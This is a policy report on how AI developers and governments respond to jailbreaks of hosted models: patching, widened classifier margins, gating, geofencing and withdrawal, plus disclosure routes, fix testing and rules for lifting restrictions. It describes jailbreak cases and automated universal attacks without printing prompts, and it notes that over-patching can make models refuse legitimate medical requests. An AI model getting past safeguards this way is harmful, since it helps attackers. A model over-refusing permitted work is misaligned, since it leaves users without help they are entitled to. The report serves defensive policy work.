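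The procedure should also state which grade to assume during a dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI are already cautious when they are unsure what a model can do. Anthropic applied stronger protections to a new model in May 2025 before it had determined that the model needed them, and OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Neither has made an equivalent promise about jailbreaks. They could use the higher of two disputed grades until an independent laboratory had repeated the test, as long as the temporary measures were easy to reverse.

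## Choosing between patching, gating, geofencing and withdrawal

Developers can respond to a jailbreak in at least eight ways, from watching for it in their logs to taking the model offline. Some of the harshest measures take only hours to put in place while some of the mildest take weeks, so a developer may need one response for the first few days and another after that. The times in this table are rough estimates for a hosted model.

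| Response | Time to take effect | What it works against | Main cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | Immediate | Nothing directly, but it shows whether anyone is using the technique | Less privacy |
| Patch the classifier | Hours to weeks | The reported technique and close variants | Some extra blocked requests |
| Widen the safety margin | Hours | Many techniques aimed at the same kind of request | Many extra blocked requests |
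| Send blocked requests to a weaker model | Immediate, once set up | Requests that only the stronger model can fulfil | Worse answers |
| Ban accounts | Minutes per account | Attackers the developer has identified | Occasional wrongful bans |
| Gate a capability | Days with a list of vetted users, otherwise weeks | Attackers who cannot pass the vetting | Unvetted users lose the capability |
| Geofence | Hours by internet address, weeks with identity checks | Casual attackers in the blocked countries | Everyone there loses access |
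| Withdraw the model | Hours | Every jailbreak of the hosted model | Everyone loses access |

### Logging, patching and widening the safety margin

If a jailbreak provides no uplift, logging and monitoring its use may be enough. The developer writes a search that recognises the technique and runs it on stored and new conversations. The developer also decides in advance what would trigger a stronger response, such as use of the jailbreak by anyone other than the researcher who reported it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, stored logs can reveal patterns of misuse that real-time checks miss, but some users may not want companies to keep their conversations. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days.

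How long a patch takes depends on which safeguard the developer changes. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to look for harmful content, and the developer can change them by rewriting the instructions. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal calculations, are also fairly quick to retrain. Training a full classifier takes longer.

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to patch. Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is closer to their view. Within 18 days of the government's order, it had a classifier that blocked over 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique, and it was negotiating with officials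 for much of that time.

A patch works best against a narrow jailbreak that the developer fully understands. It is less reliable against a universal jailbreak, because attackers can search across many harmful tasks for a variant that still works. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeated patches can make a model so cautious that it refuses legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

Widening the safety margin is faster because it requires no new training. A classifier typically estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer blocks everything above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can stop techniques the developer has never seen, as long as the classifier still scores the requests as slightly suspicious, but it doesn't stop a technique that makes a harmful request score the same as an ordinary one.

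Because harmful requests are rare, a lower cut-off can block many harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If a lower cut-off catches 50 more of the harmful requests but raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 3%, the developer blocks about 400 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it released Fable 5 with its widest margin yet. A lower cut-off is easier to justify as a temporary measure, since the developer can restore the old one once a patch is ready.

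### Sending requests to a weaker model and banning accounts

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A wide safety margin is therefore less disruptive, because a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer. This fallback does not stop jailbreaks by itself, because a successful jailbreak gets past the classifier.

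The fallback protects only against abilities that the weaker model lacks. In the Amazon report, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so sending such requests to Opus would have kept little from an attacker beyond what Opus's own safeguards blocked. The same fallback would protect far more against a jailbreak that unlocked abilities specific to Fable 5. A developer could also send every request of a certain type to the weaker model until a patch was ready, which would work even if the classifier could not identify the harmful ones.

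Banning accounts works against known attackers, whatever technique they use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had jailbroken Claude and used it in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company banned the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them, but a few of the intrusions succeeded. Bans are therefore most useful when monitoring is quick and new accounts are hard to get. They are also the most precise response, because a correct ban does not affect legitimate users.

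### Gating a capability

Gating leaves the jailbreak working but reduces the number of people who can try it. The developer checks who users are, what they plan to do and whether they can be trusted, then gives approved users access to a capability blocked for everyone else. This suits jailbreaks that no one can patch soon, especially if the capability also has important legitimate uses. For example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer could let verified medical researchers discuss pathogens more freely for vaccine work.

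In the clearest recent example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so the government could let some of them use it again while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic doesn't vet Fable 5 users this way, so it aims to block high-risk security work, such as penetration testing, even for professionals who do it legally.

Vetting takes time and tends to favour large, established organisations over independent researchers. It also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring users with extra access to follow good security practices, so that attackers cannot gain that access through them.

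### Why geofencing stops few determined attackers

The simplest form of geofencing blocks internet addresses that appear to be in certain countries. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country. A user can also buy access from a reseller or work through a company in an allowed country.

Identity checks make a geofence harder to evade, and a rule based on nationality cannot work without them, because an IP address shows roughly where a user is but not their nationality. If Anthropic had verified its users' identities by June, it could have kept the models available to Americans instead of suspending access for everyone.

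Even with good checks, a geofence does nothing about domestic attackers. Suppose 60% of attackers are in the blocked countries and four in five of those can get around the block. The geofence then stops only 12% of all attackers, but it cuts off every legitimate user in those countries who doesn't bypass it. Geofencing is a poor response to a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum. It makes more sense when the threat is tied to a country, for example if a developer has to comply with sanctions.

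### Withdrawal and open weights

Withdrawing a hosted model stops every jailbreak of it, including ones nobody has reported. It is also quick, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline less than five hours after receiving the written order. However, attackers keep any exploits or instructions they already have, and legitimate users may move to a model with weaker safeguards.

A developer cannot withdraw open weights once people have downloaded them. It can delete its download page and close its hosted service, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. Each copy can run without the developer's classifiers, logs or account bans. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, so patching one jailbreak would make little difference even if the patch could reach them.

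The main decision about an open-weight model therefore has to come before release. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers trained the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level for biological risk. This test is more relevant to open weights than a count of successful jailbreaks, because it estimates what attackers could do after removing the safeguards.

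Developers of open models can at least fix known weaknesses in the next version, but DeepSeek did not do this for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain FAR.AI tested.

### Comparing the costs over two days

Which response is best depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it costs legitimate users. Suppose a developer needs two days to prepare a patch, and the jailbreak does H units of harm a day until then. All the figures in this example are invented:

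- **Waiting** stops none of the harm and costs users nothing.
- **A wider margin** stops 80% of the harm and costs users 10 units a day.
- **Withdrawal** stops all the harm and costs users 200 units a day.

The totals for the two days are:

*waiting = 2H*

*wider margin = 2 × (0.2H + 10) = 0.4H + 20*

*withdrawal = 2 × 200 = 400*

| Harm per day | Waiting | Wider margin | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
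| 10 | **20** | 24 | 400 |
| 100 | 200 | **60** | 400 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 420 | **400** |
| 1,000, if other models would supply 90% of it anyway | 200 | **60** | 400 |

Waiting is cheapest when H is below 12.5, the wider margin is cheapest when H is between 12.5 and 950, and withdrawal is cheapest when H is above 950. The middle range is so large because the wider margin removes most of the harm at a twentieth of the cost of withdrawal.

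The last row counts only the harm that a restriction could prevent. If attackers would do 90% of the damage with other models anyway, a jailbreak that does 1,000 units of harm a day counts as 100, and the wider margin is again the better choice. Withdrawal would then be worthwhile only if the total harm exceeded 9,500 units a day. In that situation, improving the other models' safeguards could prevent much more harm. FAR.AI
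 published a proposal for doing this, the "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", alongside its leaderboard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in production.

The threshold for withdrawal also depends on how well the wider margin works. If the margin stopped 50% of the harm instead of 80%, withdrawal would be the better choice when the harm exceeded 380 units a day. If it stopped 95%, the threshold would be 3,800. A developer can measure the margin's effectiveness within hours by running the technique against the new cut-off, but a good estimate of the harm might take weeks.

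A withdrawal may also last longer than planned. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. At 200 units a day, a withdrawal of that length would lose 3,800 units and would be better than two days of a wider margin only if the harm exceeded 9,450 units a day. Anyone proposing a withdrawal should therefore estimate how long it will take to finish the patch and to get permission to end the withdrawal.

### What developers have promised to do

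Anthropic wants to use its severity scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks, but it has promised a specific response only for the worst ones. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banking systems. In that case, Anthropic will start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

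Anthropic does not specify the preliminary mitigations it promises, so they could range from a wider margin to a withdrawal. By the time a jailbreak matches the example, an attack is already under way. Confirming the severity could also take a long time, though a team working around the clock should shorten the delay.

The published CJS draft gives no full table of responses for its grades. The Frontier Model Forum's November proposal, which Ferreira likens to CVSS, probably leaves the same gap, since CVSS scores do not come with prescribed responses. The Forum's earlier account of industry practice describes escalating interventions, from blocking an answer to ending the session, asking a person to review it or, in severe cases, contacting the police. But these address one user's behaviour, and the developer still has to decide what to do about a model that thousands of people could jailbreak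 in the same way.

Outside researchers have little influence over this decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the clearinghouse they propose could give regulators a basis for mandatory deadlines. CNAS recommends that the US government collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and calibrate its response. Either proposal would require someone to decide what action each grade should lead to.

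### The case for fixing a response to each grade

A fixed mapping would assign a response to each grade in advance. For example, CJS-2 might require a patch within two weeks, CJS-3 a wider margin within a day, and CJS-4 gating or withdrawal.

The main advantage of publishing a table that matches restrictions to jailbreak grades is predictability. A hospital that uses a model could find out which kinds of jailbreak would cut off its access, and arrange a backup. The developer could build and test each measure before needing it. The table would also make it harder for a company to ignore a serious finding, or for a government to shut down a model over a minor one.

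*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* makes a similar argument for the AI model hazard levels it proposes, which follow the categories used for nuclear facilities. It argues that without such standards, regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them, and courts find it harder to decide who is liable.

The comparison with nuclear facilities works better for models than for jailbreaks. A facility's hazard changes slowly, so officials have time to classify it and inspect the safeguards. A jailbreak can go from a researcher's private notes to a public forum in an afternoon, and a single patch can then make it almost useless.

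### What a score leaves out

CVSS scores do not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed to the public, or whether an attacker can automate the attack. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have similar gaps.

CJS covers some of this through discoverability and ease of weaponization. But a public technique gets the full discoverability score even if nobody is using it, so the score doesn't change when attacks begin. CJS also does not account for whether a jailbroken model can reach a company's live systems. If it can, the best first response may be for that company to cut the model's permissions, which would protect the company without affecting anyone else.

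A score also doesn't show how well each response would work. In the example with invented figures, two jailbreaks could each do 1,000 units of harm a day and have the same grade. If a wider margin stopped 95% of the harm from one and 50% from the other, the developer should widen the margin for the first and withdraw the model for the second. Anthropic's draft accounts for part of this problem by letting graders raise the level when no fix is available soon. But the grade then mixes how bad the jailbreak is with how hard it is to fix, and a reader cannot tell which of the two raised it.

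### SSVC and BOD 26-04

The main alternative in software security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The person responsible for a system answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action, instead of calculating a score. The method is called "stakeholder-specific" because different organisations need different trees. A software maker decides how quickly to write a fix, while a company that uses the software decides how quickly to install it.

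The US government adopted this approach two days before it restricted Fable 5. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off lower-risk ones. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, CISA linked the change to AI because AI is helping people find more flaws and attackers exploit them sooner.

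Securin, a security company, lists the four questions in the directive:

1. Can the public reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attack give partial or total control?

If the system is exposed and the flaw is known to be exploited, is fully automatable and gives an attacker total control, the agency has three days to fix it. The agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. Otherwise the deadline is 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, depending on which of these conditions are met. These deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires cloud providers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

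BOD 26-04 is itself a fixed mapping, because the same answers always lead to the same deadline. This provides much of the predictability that supporters of fixed responses want, without relying on a severity score. The directive is also less drastic than automatic withdrawal, since it sets a deadline for the repair and lets the agency decide how to meet it.

Deadlines do not guarantee repairs. According to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, another security company, organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This should be less of a problem for hosted AI models, because a developer can patch the model for all its users at once, while a software fix helps only those who install it.

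### A decision tree for jailbreaks

Three of the directive's questions apply fairly directly to jailbreaks: whether unvetted users can reach the model, whether anyone has used the technique in an attack, and whether an attacker can reuse it without skilled work each time. A decision tree for jailbreaks also needs a question about uplift, because some jailbreaks give attackers nothing new.

A simple version could begin with two questions:

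1. **Does the technique work on the production system?** If repeated tests fail, log and watch for it, and test it again on the next model.
2. **Does it provide uplift?** If not, patch it as part of normal maintenance. If nobody knows yet, assume that it does and run a comparison with other models within three days.

For jailbreaks that provide uplift or might do so, the response would then depend on how bad the harm could be and who has the technique. The deadlines here are illustrative and borrow two of CISA's time limits:

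| | No sign that attackers have it | Public or already in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage is limited and repairable** | Patch within 14 days | Widen the margin at once, ban the accounts involved and patch within 3 days |
| **Damage could be irreversible or affect critical systems** | Widen the margin at once and patch within 3 days | Gate the capability at once, or withdraw the model if gating cannot isolate it |

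The table puts irreversible harm in the stricter row even if the technique is still secret, since a leak could leave too little time to react. If a secret technique leaks, the developer moves one column to the right the same day. The developer should also move to a stronger response if tests show that the wider margin does not stop the technique.

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government would have agreed that the Amazon technique worked and could have treated its uplift as unknown. If they had assumed serious damage was possible, the tree would have led to a wider margin and a quick patch. Withdrawal would have required evidence that attackers already had the technique, and the suspicions about a China-linked group never led to public evidence. After Anthropic reproduced the results on weaker models, the finding would have moved to normal maintenance. Officials might still have disputed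 that comparison, but they would have had to say which answer in the tree they thought was wrong.

A decision tree is only as reliable as the information behind it, and Resilient Cyber warns that SSVC depends on vulnerability data that is still incomplete. For jailbreaks, a developer that wants to avoid a strict response could search its own logs carelessly and report that it found nothing. The people choosing a response should therefore record how thorough the search was, and treat "no evidence of use" after a one-hour search as an unknown.

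### Restricting first when the uplift is unknown

The precautionary argument is that a developer can restore access to a model but cannot undo a successful attack. If nobody knows how much a jailbreak helps attackers and the worst outcome is irreversible, the developer should restrict the model first and investigate afterwards.

The worst outcomes are realistic enough to plan for. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. This shows that some dangerous people are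 interested in jailbreaks, but not that any particular jailbreak would enable them to carry out such an attack.

The comparison can account for this uncertainty by using expected harm. Suppose a jailbreak has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of harm a day and a 10% chance of doing 10,000. The expected harm is 1,090 units a day, which is above the withdrawal threshold of 950, even though the actual harm is probably only 100.

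Now suppose that a test during the first day will show which case is true. If the harm turns out to be 100, the developer uses a wider margin on the second day, and if it is 10,000, the model is offline that day. The expected totals are:

| Plan | Expected total over two days |
|---|---|
| Wider margin on both days | 456 |
| Withdrawal on both days | 400 |
| Wider margin on day one, then follow the test | 275 |
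| Withdrawal on day one, then follow the test | **247** |

Withdrawing first is the best plan here only because the developer runs the test and acts on the result. Much of the benefit comes from learning quickly, so even starting with the wider margin is better than a two-day withdrawal without a test. Withdrawing first is also no longer the best plan if the chance of the bad case is below about 9%.

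An unlimited precautionary rule would be unworkable because uplift is nearly always unknown when a report arrives, so the developer would have to take its model offline for almost every credible finding. Rivals and pranksters could exploit the rule by sending a steady stream of reports. Withdrawal can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a hospital's security team loses the tool it would have used to find a flaw before criminals did.

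The precautionary case is strongest when testers have reproduced the technique, a wider margin has failed to stop it, and the unguarded model could help cause mass casualties. The case is generally stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and few legitimate users need detailed help with making one more dangerous. Victims can repair the damage from many cyberattacks, and defenders also lose the abilities that a restriction blocks. An attack on a power grid or a hospital could still kill people, so a short restriction can be justified in cybersecurity too.

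Any precautionary restriction should have an end date and a named test that could end it sooner. For a jailbreak whose uplift is uncertain, the test could be whether other available models can do the same tasks under the same conditions. If the date passes without a result, whoever wants to keep the restriction should have to explain publicly why the test is taking so long and what evidence justifies an extension.

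## Disclosing the finding, testing the fix and lifting the restriction

A restriction can end once the developer has fixed the jailbreak and someone has checked the fix. First, the person who found the jailbreak has to report it to every affected developer, preferably before attackers learn of it. Software companies have long used a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure, and AI companies have adopted parts of it.

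### Coordinated disclosure in software

The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and keeps it secret for a fixed period, traditionally a few months, while the maker prepares a fix. The finder may then publish, even if the maker has not finished. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users learn from the publication that they should install the fix. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify them all. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

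The timetable usually allows for exceptions. Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, may allow extra time if a patch is unusually complex to deploy or affects an unusually large number of systems. It allows less time than usual if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Before sending many reports to one project, it tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

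The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has also handled jailbreaks this way. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording across products, the first on eight and the second on seven. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published 50 days later, on 25 April. Meta had 38 days' notice and X had 17.

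The result was less informative than a normal software advisory. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the techniques, but it published a statement from only one, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw. CERT/CC listed the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown, so readers could not tell which products still had the problem.

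### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak patch may stop only one wording of an attack, whereas a software patch usually corrects the faulty code and so stops every attack that relies on it. Developers often train models to resist known attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-Red model finds new ones automatically. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui objects that this training amounts to giving the model a list of forbidden things, and that no such list is complete. Willison (2026) quotes researchers with a similar view of prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. They expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models get much better at recognising where their instructions come from.

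Automated attacks make the problem worse, because blocking the prompts an attack has already produced does little to stop it from producing more. The UK AI Security Institute has published information about a method that develops universal jailbreaks without human help. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which people had attacked for over 3,700 hours with only one full success.

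One technique can also affect many companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each one. The first CERT/CC technique would have required eight reports, possibly under eight different sets of rules. A shared deadline is also hard to meet. If each company independently had an 80% chance of finishing a fix in time, the chance that all eight would finish is only about 17%. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* therefore argues that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and how to reduce them.

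Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing a software vulnerability, because anyone can copy a prompt. It also does less good, because users of a hosted model have no patch to install. But if nobody publishes anything, slow developers feel little pressure to act and the public cannot tell how well companies respond. A reasonable compromise is to name the affected models and report the grade and the time the fix took, but leave out the prompts. Even a general description can help a skilled attacker by revealing which idea works, so finders should be more careful when a technique still works on another company's model or on an open-weight model.

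### The reporting routes and their terms

The terms depend heavily on the type of harm:

| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Finders may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Researchers it accepts | Findings stay secret, even after a fix, unless Anthropic consents. |
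| OpenAI's biology bounty | Researchers it accepts | The NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | CERT/CC notifies the affected companies and later publishes an advisory. |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members share information with one another under an agreement. |

Unlike the biology bounties, the open cyber programme pays nothing.

Other reports have no clear route. Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty covers its software but not jailbreaks, which the company asks finders to report by email. Under the bounty, it promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. It is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks reported by email.

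Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google relies on feedback forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these forms, and when they used the ordinary feedback button they received no acknowledgement and could not track their report. The forms are also for reporting a particular answer, so a finder cannot properly explain a technique that produces many harmful answers.

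In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. The tool could spare finders from contacting each company, but only if developers respond to CERT/CC.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism

In their August 2026 article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. Nothing comparable had happened in biology.

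Safety is also a good reason for stricter terms in biology, because a leaked answer could help someone cause irreversible harm. That risk justifies keeping prompts and dangerous answers secret. It is a weaker reason to stop researchers from ever mentioning a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed, or to leave unclear whether they may warn a second company.

Secrecy can also lower a finding's grade, because a confidential technique scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale. This is reasonable while the technique stays secret, but it gives a developer that grades its own model another reason to want strict NDAs.

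Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from acknowledging reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks might help plaintiffs prove negligence. The motive is plausible, though an understaffed safety team would also leave many reports unanswered.

They ask developers to make four changes now:

- **Narrower NDAs.** Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected companies.
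- **A public grading rubric.** An outside expert could judge this well enough to hear appeals. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics.
- **Year-round reporting.** Programmes would cover both cyber and weapons-related jailbreaks.
- **Regular sharing between companies.** Developers would routinely exchange data on jailbreaks and fixes through the Frontier Model Forum.

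Besides grading findings and notifying companies, the proposed clearinghouse would eventually vet the people who submit reports, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and credit them publicly. It would also publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the findings are, and how long fixes take. These statistics would be valuable because outsiders currently have to rely on what each company chooses to report. But the clearinghouse would hold many of the most dangerous prompts in one place, making it an attractive target for spies and criminals.

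Developers have met some of these demands. OpenAI made its biology bounty continuous in July, and the Frontier Model Forum's November rating system could become a shared rubric if members adopt it. Google, however, does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks.

### When finders keep a technique secret

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak but said he was withholding it because he feared that publishing it would lead to bans on models. Keeping the technique secret makes his claim hard for anyone else to check. His claims also call for caution because the month before, Anthropic had rejected his claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

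His explanation is useful evidence about incentives, even if the jailbreak did not work. Fable 5 had just been offline over a finding that Anthropic classed as minor. People who search for jailbreaks often use the models themselves, so they may keep quiet about the findings that would lead to the harshest response.

Withholding a technique from the public is good for safety if the finder tells the developer. If the finder tells nobody, the weakness stays open, and the next person to discover it may be a criminal. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid, legitimate ways to report jailbreaks, some people may sell them on the black market. One person's statement cannot show how common such behaviour is, but developers could learn more by comparing the number and severity of reports they received before and after the June suspension.

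### Testing the original technique again

The first test of a fix is to rerun the original prompts under the original conditions. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked a jailbreak as "resolved" when it still worked. He says that he retried the same prompts a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, that Claude was still vulnerable, and that Anthropic did not answer his reports. The technique, Inception, shares its name with one in CERT/CC's 2025 advisory.

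If his account is right, the fix may never have worked, a later change may have undone it, or Anthropic may have fixed only some of its models. A developer can guard against all three by adding the original prompts to a permanent set of tests and running them on every model after each update.

The tester has to repeat the attempt many times. By the 3/n rule, if none of 300 trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. Anthropic did not publish the number of trials behind its 99% figure for the June classifier.

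It is tempting to require zero successes, but this rejects many good fixes. Suppose the goal is to show that a technique now works less than 1% of the time. A tester could run 300 trials and allow no successes, or run 1,000 and allow up to four. Both results put the upper bound at or just below 1%, but a good fix is much more likely to pass the longer test:

| True success rate after the fix | Chance of passing with 0 successes in 300 | Chance of passing with up to 4 in 1,000 |
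|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 82% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

These figures assume independent trials, so the tester should spread them over many harmful requests.

### Testing variants and harmless requests

The next test uses new versions of the technique. People who did not build the patch should write them, and the developer should not see them before the test. Otherwise the developer may train the classifier on the examples the tester uses to judge it.

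The tester should report the success rate of the best variant as well as the average. Suppose 19 of 20 variants never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is only 2.5%, but an attacker who finds the working variant will succeed about half the time.

Another useful measure is how long an expert needs to get past the patch. The UK institute already measures whole systems this way, and Davies emphasises that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. If the original jailbreak took an expert five hours to find and a working variant takes 20 minutes, the patch probably blocks little more than the original wording. If the variant takes another five hours, the patch blocks much more, even though the expert eventually succeeded.

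The last test measures the effect on legitimate users. The tester sends the same harmless requests to the old and new safeguards and counts how many results change. Most of the sample should be work that resembles the blocked behaviour, such as debugging and code review, because a classifier that wrongly blocks many code reviews could still allow every request for a recipe or poem.

For example, suppose that out of 10,000 harmless coding requests, the new classifier blocks 130 that the old one allowed and allows 10 that the old one blocked. The net increase is 120, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

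*1.96 × √(130 + 10) ≈ 23 requests*

The true increase is therefore probably between 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. A model that receives a million such requests a day would block roughly 10,000 to 14,000 more of them. Anthropic published no such figure for its June classifier, so outsiders cannot judge whether the fix was worth the extra blocked requests.

### Why a good patch still needs monitoring

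A technique that developers block 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of working at least once in 69 independent attempts, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. An attacker with a script can make that many attempts in minutes unless something stops them.

The calculation applies fully only if every missed request produces a harmful answer. Anthropic did not expect that of the requests its June classifier missed.

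Banning accounts after failed attempts reduces the risk considerably. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance that an attacker succeeds before the ban is:

*p / (p + (1 − p)d)*

With p at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of a ban after each failed attempt | Attacker with one account succeeds | Attacker with ten accounts succeeds |
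|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% |

Bans are therefore far more effective if the developer can link accounts that belong to the same person. The developer also needs to find jailbreaks that its real-time safeguards missed. For its biological and chemical safeguards, Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers to check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These later checks can stop the attacker's next attempt, but the attacker keeps any answer the model has already given.

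### Rules for lifting a restriction

An exit rule sets out in advance what has to happen before a restriction ends. No developer or government appears to have published a complete one for jailbreaks, though some have published related commitments. The rules in this table are only examples:

| Question | Possible rule | Closest published commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the fix? | A laboratory that neither built the patch nor found the jailbreak | Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing |
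| What counts as a pass? | At most 4 successes in 1,000 trials of the original, no unseen variant that works more than 5% of the time, and an acceptable rise in false blocks | None; Anthropic published its 99% figure only after the fix |
| How long can the restriction last? | 14 days, unless whoever imposed it publishes reasons for an extension | None for jailbreaks; CISA sets deadlines for repairing software flaws |
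| What reopens the case? | The same dangerous behaviour returns, the technique works on a new model, or logs show that attackers are using it | OpenAI has promised to review its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing |

The clearest public condition for lifting the June order on Fable 5 was David Sacks's request for a patch. He did not say who would decide whether the patch worked or how well it had to work. Neither the government nor Anthropic published a pass mark for CAISI's tests, and Anthropic gave no rule for what would lead to another suspension.

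With a pass mark, Anthropic would have known what its patch had to achieve, and the government could have rejected an inadequate one without appearing arbitrary.

The hardest choice is what to do if the time limit passes without a clear result. For a cybersecurity jailbreak, the restriction should usually lapse, because defenders also need the model and a government could otherwise keep it offline by delaying the tests. For a jailbreak that could help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, it is safer to keep the restriction until the fix passes. In that case, the developer should be able to ask a second laboratory to run the tests if the first is too slow.

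The developer can also lift a restriction in stages. It could first restore access for vetted users, then for the public with a wide safety margin, and narrow the margin after several weeks without signs of misuse. Each stage would provide more evidence from real use while limiting the damage if the fix failed.

Milder measures need exit rules too, because a developer can easily leave a temporary safety margin in place for months. Users may not know that the margin is why their requests were blocked, so they are less likely to complain than they would be about a withdrawn model. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to keep refining the new classifier so it blocks fewer harmless requests, but it set no target or date.
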